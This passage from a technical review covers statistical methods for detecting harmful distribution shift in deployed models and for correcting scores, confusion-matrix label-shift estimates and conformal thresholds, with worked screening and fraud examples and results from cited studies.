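The test above tracks the average loss over all cases since deployment, which Podkopaev and Ramdas call the running risk. If a system works well for a long time before a shift, the low losses from that period dilute the later errors in the average. If the error rate in the example stays at 10% for a while and then jumps to 30%, the delay before the alarm depends heavily on when the jump comes.

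| Labelled cases before the shift | Labelled cases from the shift to the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 400 |
| 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| 10,000 | About 11,700 |

More precise bounds would not help much. After 10,000 good cases, the average itself doesn't reach 19.3% until 8,700 bad cases have arrived.

One remedy that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm when any test does. The test that starts at the shift leaves the earlier, good period out of its average. The guarantee is weaker because, with an endless supply of new tests, one will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator can only limit how often this happens. If each test has a chance δ of a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases. With δ at 1 in 100,000, that is at least 100 days for a system that receives 1,000 labels a day, if the bound on the old risk is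 right. The stricter level raises the delay in the example from 400 cases to about 750, but the delay no longer depends on how long the system worked well before the shift.

Shekhar and Ramdas achieve something similar with two confidence sequences, one running forward from the first case and the other running backward from the latest. After a shift, the forward sequence still reflects mostly old cases, and the backward one mostly new cases. The operator raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. Their bound on the expected delay does not grow with the length of the good period, but it depends on the size of the change. In their simulations, halving the change roughly quadrupled the delay. The method also estimates when the shift began, which helps an operator decide which past decisions to recheck. But their version for harmful shifts has no tolerance, so given enough data it would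 raise an alarm over a tiny increase in risk.

### Making a few labels go further

All these tests count labelled cases, and labels are often scarce. If reviewers audit 20 random cases a day, the 400 cases in the example take 20 days. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by having a second model label the remaining cases. The second model makes mistakes too, so they use the few true labels to correct for them. In each period, the estimate of current risk is

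estimated risk = η × A + B − η × C

A is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, calculated using the second model's labels. B is the average loss on the audited cases using their true labels, and C is the average loss on the audited cases using the second model's labels. The weight η (eta) sets how far the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the system is wrong on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled cases and 14% of 50 audited cases, judged by the second model's labels. Judged by the true labels, it is wrong on 20% of the audited cases. With η = 1, the estimate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18%. The audited cases happened to be a little harder than the rest, and the formula adjusts for that.

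The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because A and C contain the same expected error and cancel out. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, which tightens the lower bound and brings the alarm forward. A useless one should have a weight near 0, which leaves only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data, using the formula

η = Cov(true loss, model-labelled loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model-labelled loss))

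where n is the number of audited cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. The weight is therefore larger when the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

In their experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The first experiment gradually added noise to photographs until a classifier's risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the same test using only true labels. A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm. In the second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only true labels did so at about 530. The new method thus shortened the delay between crossing and alarm by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. These gains are modest,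 and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept.

Better labelling models gave earlier alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried five on the question-answering task, and the average alarm time fell from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with the strongest. The monitored model can also label its own cases if the loss takes account of its confidence. A loss that counted only errors would always be zero, because the model's predictions would match its own labels. When the photograph classifier labelled its own cases, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

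The method can also be slower than using true labels alone, because adding and subtracting the model's labels widens the range of values the estimate can take, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this. Zhang and colleagues show that the method helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the wider range. The guarantee also depends on the audited cases being a random sample of current ones. Labels that exist only for escalated cases are not such a sample.

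### Predicting where the system makes errors

Some operators have no current labels. Calculating current risk from features alone requires an assumption, as a later section proves, so label-free methods differ mainly in their assumptions.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict from a case's features how large the first model's error will be. This can be easier than predicting the outcome itself. If a fraud detector works well except on payments from new merchants, the second model only has to learn to recognize new merchants.

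Predicted errors are usually too inaccurate to replace the real ones in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. On old labelled data, they find the cutoffs on the predicted error for which at most 20% of the cases above the cutoff actually have small errors, then choose the one that catches the most cases with large errors. In deployment, they track the share of cases above the cutoff, subtract the share of false positives measured on the old data, and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds the old level plus the tolerance.

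The guarantee against false alarms depends on one assumption, that cases with a high predicted error but a small real error do not become more common. A surge of ordinary payments from new merchants would violate it if the detector handled every payment correctly. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time, but the violations were small, often less than 1 percentage point.

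The researchers tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The older test, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that had access to the real errors. The second model's predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so the method does not need an accurate error predictor.

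Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data and ran it on data from the other states up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with about 2% false alarms, while the older test with predicted errors detected 1%. An operator could take an alarm seriously but could not assume that no alarm meant no harmful shift. Like other label-free monitors, the method cannot detect a pure concept shift.

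### Checking whether similar models disagree

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor called D3M, which tracks disagreement between models. Many slightly different classifiers can fit the same training data. They tend to agree on cases like those they were trained on, because the data largely determine the answers there. On unfamiliar cases they can disagree, and the deployed model's answer then depends partly on chance in how it was trained.

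D3M first trains a classifier whose last layer outputs a probability distribution instead of fixed scores, so drawing many variants of its predictions takes little computation. It then takes repeated batches of held-out old cases and records, for each batch, the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. Finally, it calculates the same rate for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded rates. The operator doesn't need to keep the training data, which helps when the data are medical records.

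The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy, at a false alarm rate of 10% per batch.

| New cases in the batch | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied widely across ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods on small batches.

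In a test closer to real use, a model predicted from hospital records whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the researchers trained it on data from before 2018 and ran it on later patients, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then ran it on a population that included older ones, its performance fell, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best of the other methods.

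D3M assumes that there is no concept shift and that more disagreement means more errors. The second assumption may be false, because the main model may be right where its variants are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof of the link for large increases in disagreement, but its condition is impossible to meet. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new populations. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so the disagreement rate can't rise by more than the distance. The evidence that D3M detects harm therefore comes from its experiments.

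### Separating population change from broken data

Sometimes the data pipeline starts to record cases wrongly although the cases themselves have not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. But the database may also have failed to match some users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. Those users are no more likely to leave than before, so the service needs to repair the database rather than retrain the model.

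The two causes can produce the same features, and a method that assumes the wrong cause gives bad estimates. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes with real subscriber data and estimated the model's current F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. One standard method re-weights labelled past cases to resemble the current ones. Another, optimal transport, pairs current cases with past ones and copies the past cases' labels. The table shows the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

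| Cause of the lower recorded activity | No change assumed | Re-weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both the data fault and the population change on old cases with known labels. If the database match now fails for 30% of users, they delete the same fields for a random 30% of the old users and fill the gaps in the same way. They then re-weight the old users to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect, such as country. They run the model on these altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels. Repeating the test without the fault gives an estimate of how much a repair would help.

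On 12 benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for re-weighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a smaller F1 error (0.029 against 0.034).

The method assumes that engineers have identified the fault and recorded enough to reproduce it. It also assumes that users with the same values of the unaffected variables behave as before. If people in every country start to listen less, for example, re-weighting by country will not capture the change. Because the researchers created the faults themselves, the results do not show how often engineers could identify and reproduce real ones.

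A 12-week simulation at the streaming service shows the method's value and its limits. In week 6, the database match failed for a large share of users, but the tests correctly showed that repairing it would barely help and that correcting a changed table of payment types would help most. In week 8, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before, and the model's performance fell sharply, which the method missed completely. The fall also occurred in the data without the simulated faults, and the researchers could not establish its cause. An operator relying on the method's estimates would have learned of the fall only when the labels arrived 37 days later.

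## The case for re-weighting when the mix of outcomes changes

If only the shares of the outcomes have changed, the operator can correct every stale score on the day of the alarm, without collecting new labels or retraining the model. The correction requires the old share of positives, which the operator already knows, and the new share, which the operator can estimate from the decisions or scores the system already produces.

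### Correcting a score

Write p for the old population and q for the current one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an outcome y for a case with features x in each population:

p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y) / p(x)

q(y | x) = q(y) · p(x | y) / q(x)

Under label shift, p(x | y) is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first cancels this term, which would be very hard to estimate for something as complex as an X-ray:

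q(y | x) = p(y | x) × (q(y) / p(y)) × (p(x) / q(x))

The last factor is the same for every outcome, so the operator can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1. For a system with two outcomes, this gives

corrected score = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s))

where s is the old score, a is the new share of positives divided by the old share, and b is the same ratio for negatives.

In the screening example, positives rise from 5% to 15%, so a is 3 and b is 85/95, or 0.895. A score of 20% becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.716), or about 46%. Multiplying the odds of every case by a/b, which is 3.35, gives the same result. An operator who wants to escalate every case with at least a 20% chance of being positive should therefore lower the cutoff on the old scores from 20% to 6.9%.

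When there are two possible outcomes, the correction adds the same constant to every score on the log-odds scale. This leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't fix a poor ranking. Adding such a constant removed most of the calibration error for the LendingClub loans described earlier, but finding the constant required knowing the loans' outcomes.

The same ratios can serve as weights for retraining. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier on the old cases, counting each one a times if it is positive and b times if it is negative. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, correct the scores directly instead. That takes far less computation, and they cite evidence that weighting the training cases works less well than expected in deep neural networks. (A later section examines weights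 based on the features of cases, which address covariate shift.)

### Estimating the new shares from decisions

The simplest estimate uses only the escalation rate. In the screening example, this rate is 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10)π, where π is the share of positives. Solving for π gives

π = (escalation rate − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

An escalation rate of 20.5% gives an estimate of 0.105/0.70, or 15%. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had a version of this estimate in the 1960s.

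For more than two outcomes, Lipton and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. The operator measures it on old labelled cases that the model did not train on. The screening system's confusion matrix is as follows.

| | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 80% | 10% |
| Cleared | 20% | 90% |

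Multiplying this matrix by the current shares of the outcomes gives the current shares of the decisions. The operator observes the shares of the decisions, so multiplying them by the inverse of the matrix gives the shares of the outcomes. This works even if the model is biased, uncalibrated or fairly inaccurate, because the calculation accounts for the errors recorded in the matrix.

Besides label shift, the method assumes that every outcome that occurs now also occurred in the old data, and that the matrix has an inverse. With two outcomes, the matrix has an inverse if the system escalates positives and negatives at different rates, but the estimate becomes very noisy if those rates are close. With 1,000 cases, the estimate of 15% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the system escalated 40% of positives and 30% of negatives, the standard error would be about 15 points, which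 would make the estimate useless.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound that leads to the same conclusion. The error shrinks with more old labelled cases and more new unlabelled ones, and grows if the classifier separates the classes poorly or if a class has become many times more common. They therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when it is possible to choose which cases to label. Small samples can also give impossible estimates. In the screening example, an escalation rate of 9% implies that −1.4% of cases are positive. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero.

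### Estimating the new shares from scores

Decisions contain less information than scores, since a case with a score of 95% counts the same as one just above the threshold. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses the scores themselves to find the shares under which those scores are most likely. It starts with the old shares as its estimate, corrects every score using that estimate, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

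Suppose the screening system gives only two scores, 29.6% to escalated cases and 1.2% to cleared ones, which were the shares of positives in each group before the shift. After the shift it escalates 205 of 1,000 cases, so the average score is 7.0%. Correcting the scores for a share of 7.0% raises their average to 9.0%, and repeating the correction with each new average gives 10.8%, 12.1% and 13.1%. The estimate reaches 14.9% after 12 rounds and settles at 15%. This is the same estimate as before because two scores contain no more information than the decisions. A full range of scores usually gives a more precise estimate. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood has no lower local peaks, so the iteration can't get stuck on a worse estimate.

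The weakness of this method is that it treats scores as real probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. This makes the scores less extreme, but the average score for a class can still differ from its true share. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant for each class:

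calibrated probability of class i ∝ exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the raw output for class i. The operator chooses T and the constants bᵢ to fit held-out labelled cases from the old population.

Alexandari and colleagues also estimate the old share of each outcome by averaging the calibrated scores on those cases rather than counting labels. If the scores average 8% when 5% of cases are positive, an operator who enters 5% as the old share will find a shift even when the mix of outcomes hasn't changed.

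They tested these choices on a network that grades photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In the original data, 73% of the photographs showed healthy eyes. They resampled the photographs to make that share 50% or 90%, then corrected the network's predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with ranges for different sample sizes.

| Calibration | Source of old shares | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
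|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average scores | +2.0 to +2.2 | +1.4 to +1.6 |
| Temperature only | Average scores | +2.2 to +2.7 | +1.6 to +2.1 |
| Temperature only | Labels | −64.5 to −65.3 | −91.4 to −91.9 |
| Temperature and class constants | Average scores | +3.8 to +4.7 | +3.6 to +3.7 |

The third row shows that the correction can fail badly even under a pure label shift. That row differs from the second only in the source of the old shares. With the class constants, both sources gave the same accuracy because the constants had removed the bias.

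Calibration also determines which estimation method is better. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, under the largest shifts, the iterative method without calibration had about nine times the squared error of the confusion-matrix method. After calibration with class constants, it had about a quarter of that method's error. Under mild shifts, the two methods were almost equal.

### Many classes and rare classes

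Most of this evidence comes from tasks with few classes and plenty of examples of each. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, trained classifiers on photographs with 100 classes, where the rarest class had as few as one fiftieth as many examples as the most common. They measured error in the estimated shares by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. In the most unbalanced setting, the confusion-matrix method had errors of 0.65 to 2.26 across five test mixes, compared with 0.23 to 0.34 for maximum likelihood. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has more classes, the confusion-matrix method did better, with errors of 0.30 to 0.35 compared with about 1.5 for maximum likelihood. An operator with many rare classes therefore can't assume that either older method will work.

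Hu and Barria's own method in effect adds imaginary cases of each class to the count and adjusts their number as it goes, which makes the estimates less erratic when a class has few real cases. The method had the lowest error in all their tests, and its error was 0.14 to 0.18 on ImageNet with the same test mixes. In the hardest of these, correcting the predictions with its estimates gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the confusion-matrix method and 46.0% for maximum likelihood.

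Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to reduce the dependence on calibration. Their method first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, corrects each prediction using the count so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. This requires the most likely class to be right, but not its exact probability. They report that the method consistently beat maximum likelihood on handwritten digits and small photographs. But it assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and it would suit the screening example poorly, because 70% of escalated cases there were negative before the shift and a count of most likely classes would miss many of the positives.

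### Following a mix that keeps changing

These estimates describe a batch of cases with one mix, but a real mix may change every day. Lipton and colleagues point out that if an operator uses a window of recent cases, a longer window gives a less noisy estimate, but some of its cases are out of date. In the screening example, the standard error is about 2 points with a window of 1,000 cases and 18 points with a window of 10.

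Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, judge methods for this problem by their dynamic regret:

dynamic regret = sum over all periods of (risk of the system used − risk of the best model for that period)

This measure compares the system with someone who knows each period's mix in advance and always uses the best model for it. An older measure, static regret, compares the system with the best single model across all periods. That standard is too easy to meet if positives alternate between 5% and 15% of cases, because no single model works well for both mixes.

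Bai and colleagues use a confusion matrix to estimate the current share of each class. They then estimate a model's current risk by weighting its average loss on old cases of each class by that class's estimated share, and adjust the model a little in each period to reduce that risk. Larger adjustments work better when the mix changes quickly, but the operator does not know in advance how quickly it will change. Their algorithm, ATLAS, therefore runs several copies of the model with different adjustment sizes and gives more weight to those with lower estimated risk so far.

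The dynamic regret of ATLAS provably grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is the number of periods and V is the total change in the outcome shares over those periods. If V stays fixed, the bound on average regret per period halves when T grows eightfold. If the mix keeps changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average does not shrink.

In a simulation with 10,000 periods of 100 cases each, ATLAS reduced the error rate from 7.79% for an unadapted model to 4.04% when the mix of outcomes changed quickly and at random. A version that also used patterns in past shifts reached 3.19%. When the mix changed slowly, ATLAS had an error rate of 5.44%, compared with 4.70% for Follow the History, an older and simpler method. The added complexity of ATLAS is therefore mainly useful when the mix changes quickly.

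In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) leave the model unchanged and track only the shares. Each new case gives an estimate that is right on average but extremely noisy. In the screening example, an escalated case gives (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 129% positive, and a cleared one gives (0 − 0.10)/0.70, or −14%. Their algorithm averages these estimates over periods when the mix seems stable, using longer periods when it changes slowly. It then corrects the original scores using the formula above. This works with any model that gives probabilities, including decision trees, which Bai and colleagues' adjustments can't handle. Baby and colleagues obtain a regret bound with the same dependence on V and T, and prove that no method can guarantee a substantially better one.

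The table shows error rates from the experiments, in which the mix jumped at random and 10 unlabelled cases arrived at each of 1,000 steps. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the operator knew the true mix.

| Task | No correction | ATLAS | Baby and colleagues | True mix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16% | 13% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images | 13% | 10% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
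| Clothing images | 15% | 12% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific papers | 23% | 21% | 19% | 7.7% |

Tracking the mix achieved a little over half of the possible gain on the photographs and about a quarter on the papers. How Follow the History compares with ATLAS depends on the setup. It did better than ATLAS in Baby and colleagues' tests on the photographs, but worse in Bai and colleagues' tests. Baby and colleagues deliberately held back fewer labelled cases than earlier studies, and ATLAS needs such cases to adjust its model.

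Hu and Barria also have a version that updates the shares after every case. With 100 classes, it needed about 1,500 to 2,000 cases to settle, and on ImageNet it needed 10,000 or more. Making it react faster also made its estimates less accurate, the same trade-off as in choosing a window.

In almost all these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling labelled data, which guaranteed that cases of each class looked the same before and after. An exception is a dataset of phone sensor readings, in which people's mix of walking, driving and other movement changed naturally. The results are good evidence that the methods work under label shift, but they do not show how often real shifts are of this kind.

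### When the confusion matrix is out of date

Suppose that the share of positives in the screening example stays at 5%, but a new scanner makes healthy patients look slightly unusual, so the system now escalates 15% of negatives instead of 10%. It escalates 40 positives and about 143 negatives a day, an escalation rate of 18.25%. An operator who still uses the old matrix calculates

(0.1825 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 11.8%

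and concludes that positives have more than doubled. The correction then raises a score of 20% to 39%, and the operator lowers the cutoff on the old scores from 20% to 9%. This sends even more negatives to reviewers, whose false alarms have already risen from 95 to 143 a day.

The corrected scores are also less accurate than the old ones, so the operator would have done better to leave them alone. Before the change, 29.6% of escalated cases were positive. Now only 21.9% are, but the correction raises their average score to 51.7%.

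The formula can also underestimate the share of positives. Suppose that positives rise to 15%, but fraudsters have learned to avoid detection, so the system escalates only a third of the positives. It escalates 50 positives and 85 negatives a day, or 13.5% of cases, the same rate as before. The formula therefore gives 5%, and the operator sees no reason to change anything while the system misses 100 positives a day.

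Small changes in error rates matter more when positives are rare. If the system begins to escalate 11% of negatives instead of 10%, the estimated share of positives rises from 5% to 6.4%, which may be tolerable. But if only 0.1% of cases are positive, the same change raises the estimate to 1.5%, fifteen times the true share.

A larger sample of old labelled cases does not solve this problem, because it makes the confusion matrix more precise only for the old population. The online methods of Bai and colleagues and of Baby and colleagues have the same weakness, because their guarantees assume that the matrix stays correct. Maximum likelihood does not use a confusion matrix, but it also fails because it depends on the old relationship between scores and outcomes. With new labels, the operator could measure the matrix again or recalibrate the scores directly, as the next section describes.

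### Checks before and after a correction

Lipton and colleagues warn that a correction can damage the classifier if no shift has occurred, so they suggest correcting only after a test has found one. In the screening example, the estimate from one day's cases usually falls between 2% and 8% when the true share is a steady 5%. Testing first protects against this noise, but not against a stale matrix, because the faulty scanner would also trigger the test.

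They also describe a way to check the label-shift assumption. The operator applies the estimated weights to the old labelled cases so that their mix of outcomes matches the current estimate, then compares their features with those of current cases using a kernel test like the MMD. If only the mix has changed, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling noise.

The escalation rate alone can't provide such a check, because almost any rate is consistent with some share of positives. The operator has to compare something more detailed, such as the distribution of scores. Suppose half of the escalated positives but only a tenth of the escalated negatives used to have high scores, and the new scanner's extra false alarms all have medium scores. The table shows the escalated cases the operator should see each day if 11.8% of cases were positive, alongside those that actually arrive.

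| Score | Expected if 11.8% are positive | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 127 | 153 |
| High | 56 | 30 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the operator could reject the correction after one day without any labels. But this works only because the extra false alarms differ from real positives. If about 7% of the negatives came to look exactly like positives, the escalation rate would again be 18.25%, and the features and scores would exactly fit a positive share of 11.8%. No test without labels could then distinguish the two explanations.

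A few labels could show whether the mix of outcomes has changed or the scanner is at fault. If 11.8% of cases really were positive, about 10 of every 20 escalated cases would be positive, compared with about 4 if the scanner were to blame. Reviewers examine these cases anyway, so the check takes little extra work where they can establish the truth quickly. The operator also has to sample cleared cases to find the fraudsters who avoid detection. In the fraud example, a random sample of 100 cleared cases would contain about 12 positives, rather than the one the operator would expect.

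## The case for updating calibration and thresholds continually

Advocates of continual updating argue that populations never stop changing, so an operator should keep refitting the scores to the latest labelled cases, either on a schedule or whenever calibration slips. The operator doesn't have to find out why calibration slipped, whereas the correction in the scanner example failed because it assumed the wrong cause. Jenkins and colleagues make this case for medicine, warning that by the time someone checks an old model, doctors may already have acted on its wrong predictions. The successor to EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model described earlier, appeared some 13 years after the original.

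Continual updating depends on a regular supply of labels that represent current cases. A later section covers what happens when labels are late or selective.

### From one constant to a full refit

The smallest update adds one constant to every score on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of new score = a + log-odds of old score

The operator chooses a so that the average score equals the share of positives among recent labelled cases. Re-weighting also adds a constant, but it calculates the constant from unlabelled cases by assuming label shift. The next larger update also fits a slope:

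log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

A slope below 1 makes the scores less extreme, as temperature scaling does. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any curve that never decreases. None of these updates can put a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one. To improve the ranking or add a new feature, the operator has to refit the model, estimating the weight of every feature again.

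In the scanner example, only 21.9% of escalated cases were positive after the change. With enough labels, adding a constant would lower these cases' average score from 29.6% to 23.6%. Fitting a slope as well (a = −0.52, b = 0.87) would lower it to the correct 21.9%.

Larger updates need more labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, cites evidence that 50 labelled cases can restore most of the calibration lost in a shift. That number is unlikely to be enough when positives are rare. In the screening example, 50 random cases contain two or three positives on average, so a constant fitted to them would typically give odds that are off by a factor of about two. With 1,000 cases, the typical error would be a little under 20%.

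After an update, the operator also has to reconsider the threshold. If the threshold reflects how serious each kind of error is (say, a review is worthwhile at a 20% chance of fraud), it should stay at 20%, and the number of cases sent for review will change. If it reflects how many cases reviewers can handle, the operator should move it to keep that number the same.

### Adjusting a threshold after every case

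Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose an update small enough for an operator to make after every case. It applies to systems that give a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. A fraud detector's set, for example, might contain "fraud", "legitimate" or both. To build a set that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, the operator finds the 90th percentile of the system's errors on past labelled cases and includes every outcome within that distance of the prediction. If errors grow after the population shifts, the old 90th percentile is too small, and the sets miss the true outcome more than 10% of the time.

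The adaptive method changes the percentile using one line:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, and αₜ is the working level for case t, so the set uses the (1 − αₜ) percentile of past errors. The term errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size γ (gamma) controls how fast αₜ changes. The table shows five cases with a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments.

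| Case | Working level | Percentile of past errors | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 90.00 | Miss | 9.55% |
| 2 | 9.55% | 90.45 | Miss | 9.10% |
| 3 | 9.10% | 90.90 | Hit | 9.15% |
| 4 | 9.15% | 90.85 | Hit | 9.20% |
| 5 | 9.20% | 90.80 | Miss | 8.75% |

Each miss lowers the level by 0.45 points, which makes the next set larger, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stops drifting only when one case in ten is a miss. If a shift triples the miss rate at every level, the rate jumps from 10% to 30%, and the 20-point excess then halves about every 46 cases on average.

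Gibbs and Candès prove that over T cases the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings above, this is about 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof requires no assumption about how the population changes. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so no miss is possible and the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so every case is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1. Its net change is γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference is also limited.

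A larger step tightens the guarantee and speeds up the response to a shift, but it makes the sets erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 10% to below 0, and the next set is useless because it includes every outcome.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A system that misses 40% of outcomes in one week and 5% in each of the next six has an average miss rate of 10%. The misses could also fall mostly on one group of people. A doctor can't use the guarantee to judge how far to trust the set for a particular patient, since sets that include every possible outcome nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would also meet the target. Gibbs and Candès show that the miss rate stays near the target at most times if shifts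 are small, but only under simplifying assumptions. Their method also needs the label of each case before the next one arrives, and they leave delayed labels as an open problem.

They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and highlight four for which a fixed percentile clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year periods, the adaptive method's coverage differed from the 90% target by no more than chance would explain. When they used absolute errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility, coverage moved much further from the target.

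A second test involved predicting county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

### How often to update, and with how much data

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested updates of different sizes on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. One strategy used a series of statistical tests to choose whether to leave the model unchanged, update its constant, update its constant and slope, or refit it completely.

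The table shows the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between predicted and observed deaths across groups of patients. Lower values are better.

| Update | Numbers re-estimated | Quarterly, one quarter of data | Quarterly, two years of data | Every two years, two years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 291 | 291 | 291 |
| Constant | 1 | 29 | 32 | 70 |
| Constant and slope | 2 | 19 | 22 | 59 |
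| Chosen by tests | 7.2 on average (quarterly, one quarter of data) | 118 | 42 | 82 |
| Full refit | 15 | 358 | 25 | 77 |

In Schnellinger and colleagues' study, a full refit using three months of data was worse than no update. Three months contained about 60 deaths, or four for each number the refit had to estimate, and the large differences between patients in the refitted model's predictions were almost entirely noise. With two years of data, refitting worked about as well as the smaller updates. Updates to the constant and the slope needed only three months of data and worked better when they were made often.

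Updating did not make the model good. Its Brier score improved from 0.118 without updates to 0.113 with a constant updated each quarter, but giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored about 0.115. The study also gave updating an unrealistic advantage by using each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, when a hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes.

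In *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023), Tanner, Keogh and colleagues simulated 600 datasets in which the yearly event rate fell from 5% to 2% over five quarters. Without updates, the model's calibration got worse every quarter, although it ranked people as well as the updated models did. The researchers also imagined seven analysts who each updated the model once, at different times. These single updates worked well at some points, but quarterly updates gave better calibration.

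Updating the baseline risk (a survival model's equivalent of the constant) each quarter gave the best calibration in this scenario. In the last quarter, the model still predicted about 30% more events than occurred, probably because each update matched the previous quarter's event rate and the rate was still falling.

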